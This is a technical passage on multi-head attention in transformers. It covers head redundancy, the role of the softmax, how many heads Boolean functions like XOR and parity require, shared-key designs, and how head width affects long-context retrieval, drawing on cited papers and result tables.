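"Subspace" here therefore means the set of directions that a head has learned to read or write. Eight heads of width 64 could divide 512 dimensions without overlap, but nothing forces them to, and trained heads overlap a lot. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, examined BERT-base, a language model with 12 heads of width 64 in each layer. Each head's QK product used most of its 64 dimensions. But when they joined the query matrices of a whole layer, and likewise the key matrices, a third of the 768 dimensions captured almost all of the product, which means the heads were largely comparing tokens along the same directions.

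Shaikh, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a related redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and two other models. On ordinary web text, a linear combination of five other heads' keys accounts for about 76% of the variance in a head's keys. Untrained models mostly lack this pattern, so it comes from training rather than the architecture. Heads can have the "different representation subspaces" that Vaswani and colleagues used to explain their design, but they often don't.

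### Without the softmax, the scores merge

If heads can read the same directions, it is worth asking what keeps eight of them from being one wide head in disguise. For the choice of where to attend, the answer is the softmax. Suppose a layer simply added up its heads' scores. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, the total would be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} x_t W_i^Q (W_i^K)^\top x_s^\top = x_t \begin{pmatrix} W_1^Q & \cdots & W_h^Q \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} W_1^K & \cdots & W_h^K \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} x_s^\top ,$$

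which is the score of a single head of width $h\,d_k$. For example, queries $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$ with keys $(2,0)$ and $(1,4)$ give scores of 2 and −1, a total of 1. The joined query $(1,2,3,-1)$ and the joined key $(2,0,1,4)$ also give 1. Splitting has achieved nothing, and a softmax applied after the addition can't bring the separate scores back.

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, makes this point about a model with queries and keys but no values. With values, the collapse is complete only if all heads share one OV circuit. Heads with different OV circuits stay distinct even without a softmax, because a single wide head has one score per token and applies the same matrix to every token, so it can't vary the mixture of two matrices from one token to the next. The split therefore provides several sets of attention weights and, separately, a different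 OV circuit to go with each.

Linear attention, a family of designs that need less compute and use the scores without a softmax, offers a way to test this. A linear head stores the whole context in one matrix, the sum of the products of each token's value and key. Eight heads of width 64 store 8 × 64 × 64 = 32,768 numbers, while one head of width 512 stores 262,144. Splitting one head into eight therefore reduces the memory available for storing context by seven eighths.

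A softmax head doesn't have this problem, according to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes random keys and a query that exactly matches one of them, and calculates the ratio of noise to signal in what the head retrieves. For $N$ tokens, the ratio is about $N/d_k$ without the exponential, and about $N/e^{2(\sqrt{d_k}-1)}$ with the exponential and the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. For 1,000 tokens and a width of 64, that is about 16 without the exponential and less than 0.001 with it. A narrow softmax head can therefore still pick out a token, which lets a layer use more heads by making each one narrower.

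They then trained a 12-layer model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, with each kind of attention. Replacing the multiple heads with a single, correspondingly wider one improved linear attention and made softmax attention worse. For stability, they had replaced the softmax's division by the total with a rescaling of each head's output to a standard size. The division changes only the length of the output, which the rescaling would remove anyway, so this substitution doesn't confound the comparison. The result fits the theory well, but it comes from one small experiment, which they call preliminary.

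### Is one head held back by averaging?

The original argument for several heads was that one head has to average what it reads. This is a problem mainly when the sources are of the same kind. If "it" in the trophy sentence gives half its weight to "trophy" and half to "fit", a full-width head can pass on noun features and verb features in different directions, each at half strength, and later layers can read both. But if "it" attends equally to "trophy" and "case", the average is the same whether the trophy goes in the case or the case goes in the trophy. Marking one noun as "object" and the other as "container" doesn't help, because trophy + object + case + container is the same sum either way. An earlier layer would have to compute a combined feature such as "trophy as object". Unequal weights, say 0.7 and 0.3, could also distinguish the two arrangements, but only by weakening one of the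 signals. Two heads can fetch the object and the container separately and write them in different directions.

"Attention Is All You Need" says that averaging in a single head "inhibits" the model from attending to different kinds of information at different positions. That word seems about right, because the one-head translation model did worse but still worked, and its six layers gave it more chances to attend to different positions.

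Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms* that one softmax head can need exponentially more entries than several heads to compute the same function. In their example, each head attends to two entries, one with key and value 0 and the other with key and value 1. Given a query $q_j$, the head outputs $e^{q_j}/(1+e^{q_j})$, which goes from 0 to 1 as $q_j$ rises. Adding the outputs of twelve such heads, with independent queries, takes 24 entries, two per head. A single head that always gives the same sum needs $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ entries, even with freely chosen keys and values.

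This follows from the case where all the queries are very large, some positive and some negative. The sum of the twelve heads is then close to the number of positive queries, while the single head's output is close to the value of whichever entry has the highest score. The query directions for which a given entry has the highest score form a convex region. If that region included two different patterns of plus and minus signs, it would cross a boundary where the correct answer changes by 1, but the entry's value can't change. Each of the 4,096 sign patterns therefore needs its own entry. Making the head wider wouldn't help, and a real head can't add entries freely because it has one per token.

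This is a strong result about exact equality, and it also holds for any fixed error below 1/2 over all possible queries. For queries of limited size, an approximation can need far fewer entries. With 16 heads, outputs averaged instead of summed, and suitably scaled queries of length at most 1, the constant 1/2 approximates the output to within 0.016, while an exact copy needs 65,536 entries. Usami and colleagues also examined two real heads in the first layer of a GPT-2 model, reading 16 tokens, and showed that one head with the same key-value memory must have an error of at least 2.5%, averaged over 64 texts. The actual error could be larger, but this lower limit is nothing like the exponential gap in the theorem.

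Adler finds that splitting attention into heads can increase capacity even when each token needs only one other token, so averaging is not the only possible reason to use several heads.

### Which parts can heads share?

Several later designs share some parts among the heads of a layer, mainly to save memory during text generation. They also serve as tests of which parts need to be separate.

*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) introduced multi-query attention, which keeps eight sets of queries and eight softmaxes but only one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own output matrix. Shazeer compared it with models that save the same amount of memory by using fewer or narrower heads. All were language models with 192 million parameters, with feed-forward layers widened to make up for the lost attention parameters.

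| Attention | Query heads × width | Numbers stored per token and layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 × 128 | 2,048 | 29.9 |
| Multi-query | 8 × 128 | 256 | 30.2 |
| Standard | 8 × 16 | 256 | 30.9 |
| Standard | 4 × 32 | 256 | 31.0 |
| Standard | 2 × 64 | 256 | 31.1 |
| Standard | 1 × 128 | 256 | 31.2 |

The most useful comparison is between multi-query attention and the single head of width 128, which both have one set of 128-wide keys and values. Adding seven more sets of queries to the single head, with their own softmaxes and output matrices, recovers 1.0 of the 1.3 points that separate it from the full model. In translation, multi-query attention lost 0.2 BLEU, compared with 0.9 for the single head, and cut the decoder's time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

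Most of the benefit of splitting therefore seems to come from having several queries and softmaxes, and little from having separate keys and values. This agrees with the theorem, in which all twelve heads can read the same two entries. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the extra attention patterns and how much from the extra output matrices, because the two always come together.

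Sharing one set of keys and values among all heads lowers quality somewhat, and most later designs, such as grouped-query attention, are compromises. *GQA* reports that models converted to grouped-query attention using 5% of the original training compute came close to the quality of standard multi-head attention and were almost as fast as multi-query models.

Multi-head latent attention, used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, stores one compressed vector per token, from which each head computes its own keys and values. Both models compress a stream vector of 7,168 numbers to 512 for keys and values, and to 1,536 for queries (McCormick, 2025, *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*). All heads in a layer therefore read past tokens through the same 512 directions, apart from a short extra key for position. Including that key, each model stores 576 numbers per token and layer, where the standard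 split would need 14,336. Both models are very capable, but their overall capability is weak evidence about one component.

*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by testing a design in which all heads share a full set of keys and values and each head adds a small low-rank correction. In models from 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters, this design had a lower test loss than multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention. It also had a slightly lower loss than standard attention, which gives each head completely separate keys and values, while using 45 to 53% of the memory.

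Even the query projections can be common to all heads. Cordonnier and colleagues gave a layer one query matrix and one key matrix and let each head learn only a list of weights $m_i$, one for each shared dimension:

$$W_i^{QK} = \tilde W^Q \,\text{diag}(m_i)\, (\tilde W^K)^\top .$$

An ordinary head is the special case in which $m_i$ is 1 on that head's own block of dimensions and 0 elsewhere. With learned weights, the query and key projections could be four times smaller at the same accuracy. This saves parameters more than computation, because every head now takes dot products over all the shared dimensions. At a third of the original width, one layer had 33% fewer parameters but needed 70% more arithmetic.

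In this design, the number of heads and the number of dimensions available to each can be chosen independently. Multi-query attention also allows more query heads without storing more keys or values. The standard split ties these numbers together, and none of these experiments gives a reason to do so.

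## How many heads a computation requires

Because each softmax head can only average, some computations need a minimum number of heads. The smallest example is the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The input is the bits $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, and one attention layer has to produce the answer at the equals sign. In this setting, a single head can compute the AND or the OR of the two bits, but no single head can compute their XOR, however wide it is.

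### XOR with one head and with two

The layer has no feed-forward part. A linear readout takes the dot product of the stream vector at the equals sign with a fixed vector, and answers 1 if the result is above a threshold $\tau$. Let $r_1(a)$ be the exponential of the attention score that the first bit receives, and $v_1(a)$ the number that the readout gets from that bit's value vector. Define $r_2(b)$ and $v_2(b)$ in the same way for the second bit, and constants $r_0$ and $v_0$ for the equals sign, which also attends to itself. The equals sign's initial stream vector is the same for every input, so it only shifts the threshold. The answer is then 1 whenever this score is positive:

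$$S(a,b) = \frac{r_1(a)v_1(a) + r_2(b)v_2(b) + r_0v_0}{r_1(a) + r_2(b) + r_0} - \tau .$$

The denominator is a sum of exponentials, so it is positive, and multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of the score:

$$G(a,b) = r_1(a)\,(v_1(a)-\tau) + r_2(b)\,(v_2(b)-\tau) + r_0(v_0-\tau).$$

No term in $G$ contains both bits. The two diagonals of the truth table therefore have equal totals,

$$G(0,0) + G(1,1) = G(0,1) + G(1,0),$$

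because each side contains every one-bit term exactly once and the constant twice. But XOR needs both terms on the right to be positive and neither term on the left to be, which is impossible.

*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) credits this observation to Karthik Viswanathan and describes it geometrically. If the head ignores position, the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same vector, which lies on the line segment between the vectors for 00 and 11. A linear readout divides the space with a flat boundary, so it can't put both ends of a segment on one side and a point between them on the other.

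Two heads can do it. The first head gives each 1 an exponentiated score of 4, and gives each 0 and the equals sign a score of 1. Its value is 1 for a 1 and zero for every other token. The second head does the same with the tokens 0 and 1 swapped, and both heads write in the same direction.

| Input | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| 01 or 10 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1.33 |
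| 11 | 8/9 | 0 | 0.89 |

A threshold of 1.1 now gives XOR. The construction works because the softmax saturates. The first 1 in the input raises the first head's output by 0.67, but a second 1 raises it by only 0.22. If every token had the same score, the outputs would rise in equal steps (0, 1/3, 2/3), and the sum would be 2/3 for every input.

### One ratio per head

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to any function of $n$ bits. It defines a function's head complexity as the smallest number of heads a single attention layer with a linear readout needs to compute it, with no limit on width.

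A bit has only two values, so any quantity that depends on a single bit is a linear function of it: $r(x) = r(0) + (r(1)-r(0))\,x$. The numerator and the denominator of a head's output are therefore both affine, meaning weighted sums of the bits plus a constant. With $H$ heads, the score is

$$S(x) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{A_h \cdot x + b_h}{C_h \cdot x + d_h},$$

where every denominator is positive on every input. With one head, multiplying by the denominator leaves a single affine function. One head can therefore compute exactly those functions that a weighted vote of the bits can decide, such as AND, OR and majority.

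Multiplying the score by the denominators of all $H$ heads gives a polynomial of degree at most $H$ with the same sign as the score. The threshold degree of a function is the lowest degree of any polynomial that is positive wherever the function is 1 and negative wherever it is 0. So computing a function requires at least as many heads as its threshold degree. XOR has threshold degree 2, for example, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 - \tfrac12$ has the right signs and no affine function does.

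The bound is exact for symmetric functions, which depend only on how many of the bits are 1. The number of heads such a function needs equals the number of times its value changes as this count goes from 0 to $n$. Majority changes once, so it needs one head. "Exactly three 1s" changes twice if there are more than three bits, so it needs two. Parity, which is 1 when the count is odd, changes at every step, so $n$-bit parity needs exactly $n$ heads.

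We can show that fewer heads are not enough by averaging any polynomial with the right signs over all orderings of the bits. The result is a polynomial in the number of 1s, of no higher degree, and it must cross zero every time the required sign changes.

The matching construction uses heads in which only the equals sign has a nonzero value. Each 1 in the input draws attention away from it, so the output falls in proportion to $1/(z+r)$, where $z$ is the number of 1s and $r$ is a constant that differs between heads. For three-bit parity, three such heads can give the score

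$$S(z) = 1 - \frac{6.5625}{z+1} + \frac{39.375}{z+2} - \frac{43.3125}{z+3},$$

which is −0.31, 0.016, −0.006 and 0.016 for $z$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The signs are right, but only because much larger contributions almost cancel. Head complexity counts this as computing parity, since it sets no minimum on the margin.

Hsu and Xu independently found the same head counts for symmetric functions in a model without position information. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved the parity result by directly generalising the argument about diagonals. Suppose there are $k$ heads and $k+1$ bits. Multiplying through by the denominators makes every term a product of $k$ factors. Each factor contains at most one bit, so every term is missing at least one. Flipping the missing bit changes the parity of the input but not the term.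 The total over all odd inputs therefore equals the total over all even inputs, but computing parity would require the odd total to be positive and the even total not to be positive.

For functions that aren't symmetric, the threshold degree can be too low. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example with ten bits in two blocks of five. With each bit written as +1 or −1, the function is 1 when

$$(s_1 + \dots + s_5)(t_1 + \dots + t_5) - 3\,(s_1t_1 + \dots + s_5t_5)$$

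is positive. This is a quadratic, so two heads might seem to be enough. But two heads lead to a sum of only two products of affine functions, and in such a sum the 5 × 5 matrix of coefficients that link the two blocks has rank at most 4. Any quadratic with the right signs needs rank 5, so the function needs at least three heads.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, derived the theorems. It worked for about nine and a half hours from a written statement of the problem, without web access or further human help. The ten-bit function came from a separate search that the researchers started. The model's first example in that search had 128 bits. The proof checker Lean verified all the results, and a human expert checked that the formal statements matched the intended ones. The question came from a small model trained on modular addition, in which parity was hard to read from any single head's output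 but easy to read from all the heads' outputs together.

### Most functions need an enormous number of heads

Parity needs far fewer heads than a typical function. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all functions of $n$ bits need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads, at any embedding dimension and any numerical precision. For 30 bits, that is about 1.2 million heads, ignoring an unknown constant factor.

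The proof counts the truth tables that $k$ heads can produce. The heads affect the answer only through about $4kn$ numbers, a weight and a value for each head, position and bit value, however wide the vectors are. A classical bound on the sign patterns of polynomials then limits the number of truth tables to $2^{O(kn^2)}$. There are $2^{2^n}$ truth tables in all, so $k$ must be at least the stated size to produce most of them. Conversely, $2^n$ heads are always enough, with one head for each subset of the bits.

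A similar limit applies to any kind of model, because a typical truth table is a list of $2^n$ unrelated answers, which takes a huge number of parameters to store. Claude Shannon used the same kind of counting in 1949 to show that almost all functions need huge logic circuits. Nobody has yet found a specific, natural function that needs exponentially many heads in one layer.

Rajaraman and colleagues also show that a larger embedding dimension can't make up for too few heads. If $k$ heads can compute a yes-or-no function at all, they can do so with an embedding dimension of at most $2k+1$. For the eight heads of the 2017 base model, that would be 17 dimensions, but the real model has 512. This kind of theorem leaves out a lot. It assumes exact arithmetic, which lets a few numbers hold any amount of information, so interference between overlapping features does no harm.

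### What a feed-forward layer changes

A real transformer layer follows attention with a feed-forward layer, and for XOR this is enough to make the second head unnecessary. The first head in the table above has an output $s$ of 0, 2/3 or 8/9, depending on the number of 1s. Two neurons can turn this into the right answer:

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 4\,\text{ReLU}\left(s - \tfrac23\right) = 0,\ \tfrac23,\ 0 .$$

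The same method works for longer inputs. A head that attends evenly to all $n$ bits outputs the fraction of 1s, and about $n$ neurons can compute a zigzag function of that fraction whose value is the parity.

A stronger readout can reduce the number of heads needed. Hsu and Xu prove that if the readout is a polynomial of degree $D$ and the model has $H$ heads, then $D \times H$ must be at least the threshold degree of the function. For symmetric functions, this condition is also sufficient. Six-bit parity needs six heads with a linear readout, three with a quadratic one and one with a readout of degree 6. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) gives a version of this bound for ReLU networks. With a fixed number of feed-forward layers $\ell$ of width $m$, and a margin that isn't too small, $H \times m^\ell$ must grow almost in proportion to the number of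 input bits $n$.

The XOR proof also depends on the equals sign, whose query is the same whatever the bits are. Suppose the model instead answers at the second bit, the bits are represented as +1 and −1, and the score between two tokens is the product of their signs. The second bit always gives itself a score of 1. It gives the first bit a score of 1 if the two match and −1 if they differ, so the first bit's attention weight is 0.5 if they match and 0.12 if they differ. If the value is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, the head's output equals this weight, and the readout only has to check whether it is below 0.3. A single head of width 1 therefore computes XOR with no feed-forward layer.

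The result that started this line of work has a similar loophole. In *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026), the input is two items, then a 1 or a 2, then a marker, and the layer has to output the chosen item at the marker. The task can be done with two narrow heads but not with one head of any width. Hsu and Xu point out that this impossibility disappears if the model may answer at the token that holds the 1 or the 2. In ordinary text the attending token is usually part of the question, so the impossibility probably often doesn't apply to small tasks. Answering at such a token doesn't help much with long tasks, because holding the last bit fixed makes the query constant again, and $n$-bit parity with a linear readout still needs at least $n-1$ heads.

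Some limits hold even with a feed-forward layer, if its size stays fixed as the input grows. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every input length. They count the single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on $n$ bits this average is $n$, but for a fixed one-layer transformer it grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

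*Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the number of heads itself matters in a layer with a feed-forward part. The task is to check whether every 0 in a string of bits comes before every 1. Two heads are enough at any length. One finds the last 0, the other finds the first 1, and the feed-forward layer checks that they are next to each other. One head has only one softmax denominator, so the feed-forward layer can only check a fixed number of linear inequalities in the bits. The number needed grows without limit as the strings get longer, so one head is not enough. The paper also cites a proof by Steifer and Naskręcki that for every $k$ there is a task that one layer can do with $k$ heads but not with $k-1$.

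These are worst-case results, and a task that is hard in the worst case can still be easy on random inputs. Only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ are ordered, so a model that always answers "not ordered" is almost always right on random strings. For parity, however, Hsu shows that if the number of heads and the degree of the readout stay fixed, the layer's accuracy on random inputs approaches chance as the inputs get longer.

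### Approximate answers on long sequences

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drops two of the idealisations. Its one-layer model has a feed-forward network and only has to come within an error $\varepsilon$ of the right answer. Each task involves $D$ separate searches. Each search finds the minimum of some function over at least a quarter of the positions, and a smooth function combines the results. For example, "add the largest and the smallest number in the list" has $D = 2$.

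With $D$ heads, each can carry out one search, and a head width of 2 is enough. The number of parameters then grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ that doesn't depend on the sequence length $T$. With only $s < D$ heads of width $d_k$, the number of parameters must be at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(d_k+1)\,s + 1} - 1 .$$

Since $k$ grows in proportion to $T$, the number of parameters grows exponentially with sequence length.

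The proof is a pigeonhole argument. With too few heads, at least one search has no head that concentrates on it. Changing the tokens that matter to that search produces so many different sequences that the attention output, which has only $s \times d_k$ numbers, can't keep them all apart. Two sequences with clearly different answers must then reach the feed-forward network as almost the same vector. To separate them, the network's output must change very sharply between nearby inputs, which takes many parameters because the theorem limits every weight to a size of at most 1. The bound would fail if the weights could be very large.

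One very wide head can avoid the problem by storing the whole sequence. If each token is $d$ numbers and the head has a width of at least $T \times d$, every token can have its own block of dimensions. The head then attends evenly to all the tokens, which copies the entire sequence into one vector, scaled down by a factor of $T$, and a five-layer feed-forward network computes the output from that vector. For 128 tokens of four numbers each, the head would have to be 512 wide. The required width grows with the length of the text, so no practical language model could work this way.

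Yu and colleagues tested the theory on a task with four searches: find the maximum of a list of random vectors along each of four fixed directions, then add the four maxima. In one version, they varied only the number of heads and kept their total width at about 32. The table gives the error on new data, in millionths of the variance of the correct answers.

| Heads per layer | One layer, 8 tokens | One layer, 128 tokens | Two layers, 128 tokens |
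|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,500 | 30,300 | 428 |
| 2 | 7,170 | 10,200 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 211 | 477 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.27 | 5.3 |

In one layer, the error drops by a factor of more than 100 between three heads and four, where the theory predicts the change. But the lower bound doesn't explain the poor results with fewer heads. Even at 128 tokens, $T/4$ is only 32, which is too small relative to the total width, so the exponent $k$ is negative for one, two and three heads and the bound rules nothing out. For a layer with 32 heads of width 128, the bound would rule nothing out below about 17,000 tokens. Three heads already reduce the error to no more than 0.05% of the variance, which would be good enough for most purposes.

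The experiments on real data are less convincing. Yu and colleagues trained two-layer models to pick the right passage for a search query out of as many as 64 candidates. Going from one head to 12 raised accuracy on the training set from 15% to 99% but lowered it on new queries from 12.6% to 9.0%. They treat the levelling-off in training accuracy near 12 heads as a sign of how many separate searches the task involves. But each head had a fixed width of 32, so models with more heads were also larger, and the extra size seems to have let them memorise the 28,000 training queries. In a similar test on image classification, accuracy on new images stopped improving at about eight heads, and with 24 heads it was lower at every sequence length.

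### Several layers

Extra layers weaken all of these bounds. Two layers are enough to compute parity at every length, although the known two-layer constructions rely on unusual assumptions, such as position encodings that depend on the length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer version that uses ordinary softmax attention and avoids these assumptions.

Yu and colleagues conjecture that a deep model needs only $L \times h \ge D$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $h$ the number of heads in each. This fits their two-layer results, where the error falls sharply at two heads per layer, or four in total. If the conjecture is right, the theory sets a minimum for the total number of heads, not the number in each layer. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, 96 in each of its 96 layers, but nobody knows how to measure $D$ for ordinary text.

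Trained models can also work with fewer heads than a theoretical construction uses. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies sequences in which the next token depends on one earlier token at one of five possible distances, and the model has to work out which distance applies. The theoretical solution has three layers, with one head per distance in the second layer. Trained three-layer models with only one, two or three heads in that layer still used the same overall method, apparently by superposing several distances in one head, though how they did this is unexplained. Two-layer models couldn't solve the task with any number of heads tested.

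No theorem yet gives a minimum number of heads per layer for a deep transformer with feed-forward layers. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the more basic question of whether a specific function exists that needs exponentially many heads with a single layer but only a moderate number with a few layers.

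## Few wide heads or many narrow heads at the same cost

Theorems about the number of heads usually put no limit on their width. But a developer with a fixed budget has to hold $h \times d_k$ constant, so doubling the number of heads halves the width of each one. In the 2017 translation model, anything from four to sixteen heads worked about equally well. Theorists have since found tasks on which one choice is far better, but they disagree about whether it is few wide heads or many narrow ones.

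### The low-rank bottleneck

For a sequence of $n$ tokens, a head's scores form an $n \times n$ table with rank at most $d_k$, the head's width. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that this limits which attention patterns a head can produce. If the head is as wide as the embedding and both have at least $n$ dimensions, then for any $n$ linearly independent token vectors and any pattern of positive attention weights, some setting of the head's parameters produces exactly that pattern. The proof gives each token its own dimension, which makes every table of scores possible, and then uses the logarithms of the desired attention weights as scores.

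With fewer than $n$ dimensions, some attention patterns are impossible. For example, if the embedding is one-dimensional and the sequence has two tokens, 1 and 0, the second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are. It therefore gives both tokens a score of 0 and has to attend to them equally.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore proposed setting the head width to the sequence length, regardless of the embedding dimension or the number of heads. They also proved that a layer with fixed-width heads, each wider than the standard split allows, can compute functions that a standard layer with the same number of heads can't. But the wider heads add parameters, so the theorem doesn't compare layers with the same number of parameters.

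Their experiments with 24-layer BERT models include some comparisons that do. Most of the pre-training used sequences of 128 tokens. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| Embedding | Heads × width | Parameters (millions) | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 × 128 | 336 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 × 64 | 336 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
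| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 336 | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 × 64 | 142 | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 8 × 128 | 168 | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 8 × 256 | 218 | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 16 × 128 | 218 | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 × 128 | 319 | 90.95 | 84.9 |

The first three rows fit the theory, since scores fall once the heads are narrower than 128, but heads a quarter as wide lose less than half a point of F1. The rows with 218 million parameters share a product of 2,048, and eight wide heads do no better there than sixteen narrower ones. The scores also show no sign of a threshold at 128. Widening eight heads from 64 to 128 gains 0.09 points of F1, while widening them again to 256 gains 0.73, although the theorem gives no reason to expect a further gain.

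The model in the last row is the best evidence for the proposal, because it matches the larger models with half the embedding dimension and slightly fewer parameters. This result supports breaking the standard split and giving attention a larger share of the parameters, but it is not evidence that wide heads are better than narrow ones. In a separate language-modelling experiment, fixed-width heads also beat the standard split, although the heads were only 32 wide and the inputs had at most 256 tokens.

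Many models now read more than 100,000 tokens, so their heads cannot be as wide as the sequence is long. They also don't need to be that wide if each token attends to only a few others. Amsel and colleagues cite a proof by Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller that a width of order $\log N$ is enough for any such sparse pattern over $N$ tokens.

A construction in Adler's paper on capacity shows how so little width can be enough. Each token gets a random list of $d_k$ plus and minus ones as its key, and whichever token should attend to it gets the same list as its query. At width 64, the matching pair scores 64. Unrelated pairs typically score about 8 above or below zero, and the highest of 1,000 unrelated scores is around 26. Larger weights widen the gap until the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the match. This works only if the head can give every token its own key, which is easy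 when each token has its own dimension and harder when token vectors overlap.

### Finding the nearest point

Amsel and colleagues chose a task in which the input is $N$ points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, plus a query point $y$. The layer has to output the $x_i$ closest to $y$. Because the points can lie anywhere on the sphere, a head can't assign keys in advance.

One full-width head can do this for any $N$. Since $\lVert x_i - y \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i \cdot y$, the closest point has the highest dot product with $y$. If the QK product is $c$ times the identity matrix, each score is proportional to $x_i \cdot y$, and a large $c$ concentrates the softmax weight on the closest point. The OV product is the identity, so the head outputs that point unchanged.

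Heads of width $r < d$ have much more trouble, even with only two perpendicular points in random directions. To get the mean squared error down to $\varepsilon$, a single layer needs roughly

$$H \gtrsim \left(\frac{d}{r}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

heads, with an unspecified constant in the exponent. For errors below about $1/d$, a second bound puts the number of heads at the order of $2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$. With $d = 512$ and $r = 64$ that is $2^{252}$, but with $r = 256$ the exponent is negative and the bound rules out nothing. Amsel and colleagues proved all this for an unusually powerful kind of head. It may turn the query and an $r$-dimensional view of the points into attention weights by any rule at all, and its OV product may have full rank. A cleverer scoring function therefore wouldn't help.

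The proof starts from the difference $x = x_1 - x_2$, because the right answer depends only on the sign of $x \cdot y$. Any function on a sphere is a sum of waves, called spherical harmonics, of increasing degree $\ell$. A sign function jumps abruptly, so it contains waves of many degrees, and their strength falls slowly as $\ell$ grows. Because the task has no preferred direction, the strength at each degree is spread evenly over all the waves of that degree. There are on the order of $d^{\ell}$ such waves, but a head that uses only $r$ directions can reproduce about $r^{\ell}$ of them. Covering degree $\ell$ therefore takes around $(d/r)^{\ell}$ heads, and a smaller error requires covering higher degrees.

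When there are only two points, adding a second layer removes the need for exponentially many heads. A random head of width 1 picks the right point slightly more than half the time, by a margin of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. If each point carries a label, the next layer can count the heads' votes and look up the winner. This takes on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ heads, which is still at least hundreds of thousands for $d = 64$. For long sequences, the version published in 2025, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, conjectures that full width is necessary at any depth.

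Amsel and colleagues also trained standard transformers with $d = 64$ on 16 random points. For each point, the model had to return the farthest point, since the nearest would be the point itself. With one layer, only full-width heads learned the task accurately. Even 128 heads of width 32, with 64 times the usual attention budget, failed. The successful heads had learned a QK product very close to a large negative multiple of the identity, which is the theoretical solution with its sign reversed. The gap narrowed with more layers, but narrow heads remained clearly less accurate even when they had more parameters. In two-layer models, their accuracy also fell as the number of points grew, while full-width heads stayed accurate.

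In these experiments, a "full-width" head is as wide as a standard head in the 2017 model. The required width depends on how many independent directions a comparison has to cover, which could be far fewer than the embedding dimension for real text. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports the same pattern for in-context regression, in which a model infers a numerical rule from examples in its prompt and applies it to a new input. Transformers of various sizes failed unless their heads were nearly as wide as the input data. The paper proposes full-rank QK products built from structured matrices, which take less computation than an ordinary full-width head.

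### Wide heads and long contexts

Retrieving a passage from a long document resembles the nearest-point task, so wide heads may help language models do it. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models of two sizes and, within each size, varied only how they divided a fixed total width $h \times d_k$ into heads. In the layers that can attend to the whole context, the smaller models had 16 heads of width 128, 8 of width 256 or 4 of width 512, and the larger models had twice as many heads of each width. After pre-training on 100 billion tokens, each model trained on another 8 billion in sequences of 262,144 tokens. The retrieval scores below are averages over 13 tasks at lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens.

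| Model and test | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, retrieval | 31.3 ± 7.8 | 35.5 ± 3.6 | 41.2 ± 5.9 |
| 3 billion, retrieval | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| 3 billion after fine-tuning, retrieval | 48.3 | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| 3 billion after fine-tuning, short tasks | 49.7 | 48.6 | 50.5 |

Head width barely affected pre-training loss or scores on short tasks. It did affect retrieval, which anyone choosing a width by loss alone would have missed.

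The evidence for that effect is good but not conclusive. The smaller models varied so much between their three runs that the gap between widths 128 and 512 could be due to chance, and each larger model had only one run. But width 512 had the highest average at every length and for both model sizes.

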